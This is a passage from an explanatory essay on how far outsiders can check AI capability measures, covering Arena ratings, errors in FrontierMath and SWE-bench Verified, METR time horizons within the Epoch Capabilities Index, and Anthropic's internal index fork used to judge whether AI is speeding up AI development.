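An outsider who has Arena's votes can repeat the Bradley–Terry fit, but nobody can collect the same votes again. New visitors type different prompts and have different tastes, so a second rating measures something slightly different. Auditors came closest to a rerun when they submitted two identical copies of a model.

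If Arena publishes the conversations, other people can also judge the same pairs of answers. For questions with a right answer, this could show how often visitors prefer a wrong one. For most other prompts, disagreement wouldn't show that a vote was mistaken, because a vote records only the visitor's preference.

### Errors that an exact copy would repeat

An outsider could rerun every test, recalculate an index and get exactly the published value even if the tests were faulty. For example, Epoch AI estimates that 43% of the original problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath had errors, and anyone who reran them with the original answers would have reproduced those errors.

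The bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem, although its tasks are public and programs grade them. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the full set of 500. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks.

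These two faults can make each other worse. If a test accepts only one solution, a model that remembers the original fix can pass where a model with a different but correct fix fails. A rerun would give the same scores, and regrading with the same tests wouldn't help. Someone has to read the tasks and judge whether the tests are fair, which is easier when the tasks are public.

SWE-bench Verified is still among ECI's benchmarks. An outsider who thinks it doesn't belong there can remove it and refit the index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions a plan to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks, which would make this possible without programming.

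METR's time horizon is another benchmark an outsider may want to remove. Ho and colleagues used the agreement between their capability estimates and METR's horizons to check their scale, and the horizons weren't among the 38 benchmarks in their fit. The current ECI includes the horizons, so some agreement between the two measures is now built in. Anyone who wants to use METR's results as independent evidence has to refit ECI without them.

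### Anthropic's internal index

Outsiders can do very little to check the version of ECI that Anthropic uses internally, even though it contributes to safety decisions. Anthropic published the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) on 7 April and renamed the index in it a day later to distinguish its "internal fork of ECI" from the public leaderboard.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that part of the system card, describes the internal version, which combines Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, and covers about 300 models. Few models and tests link the internal scores to the public ones, so values from the two indices aren't comparable.

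Anthropic uses the index to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI development, one of the risks covered by its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safeguards its models require. It splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means that progress became faster. For Claude Mythos Preview, the result depended heavily on where Anthropic split the trend:

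| Split at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 depends mostly on Mythos Preview's score. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two months before Mythos Preview, and at 67.4 points a year the trend rises by about 11 points in that time. At the earlier pace, the same rise would have taken eight to nine months. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of the results, treats the faster pace as a possible sign of lasting acceleration. But if Mythos Preview's score were 4 points too high, the corrected ratio would be about 2.8. Such an error is plausible because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model and its score had wide error bars.

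According to *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but was less confident of this than for earlier models. It attributed the faster progress to advances by human researchers rather than to help from AI. An outsider couldn't confirm that explanation even by fully reproducing the index, because the slope shows how fast models improved but not the cause. That would require records of how Anthropic developed the model.

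Outsiders have the index's published slopes and charts but not the scores behind them, so they can't recalculate the index, let alone rerun the tests. They also can't see how the ratio would change with other benchmarks, although the summary lists the choice of benchmarks as one of the main weaknesses. Public ECI isn't a substitute because it has no general value for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic could make the index much easier to check, without revealing any test questions, by publishing the table of scores with codes in place of the benchmarks' names. The fit needs only these scores, so outsiders could repeat it, remove benchmarks and try other places to split the trend. They would still have to trust that the scores were correct and the tests were sound.
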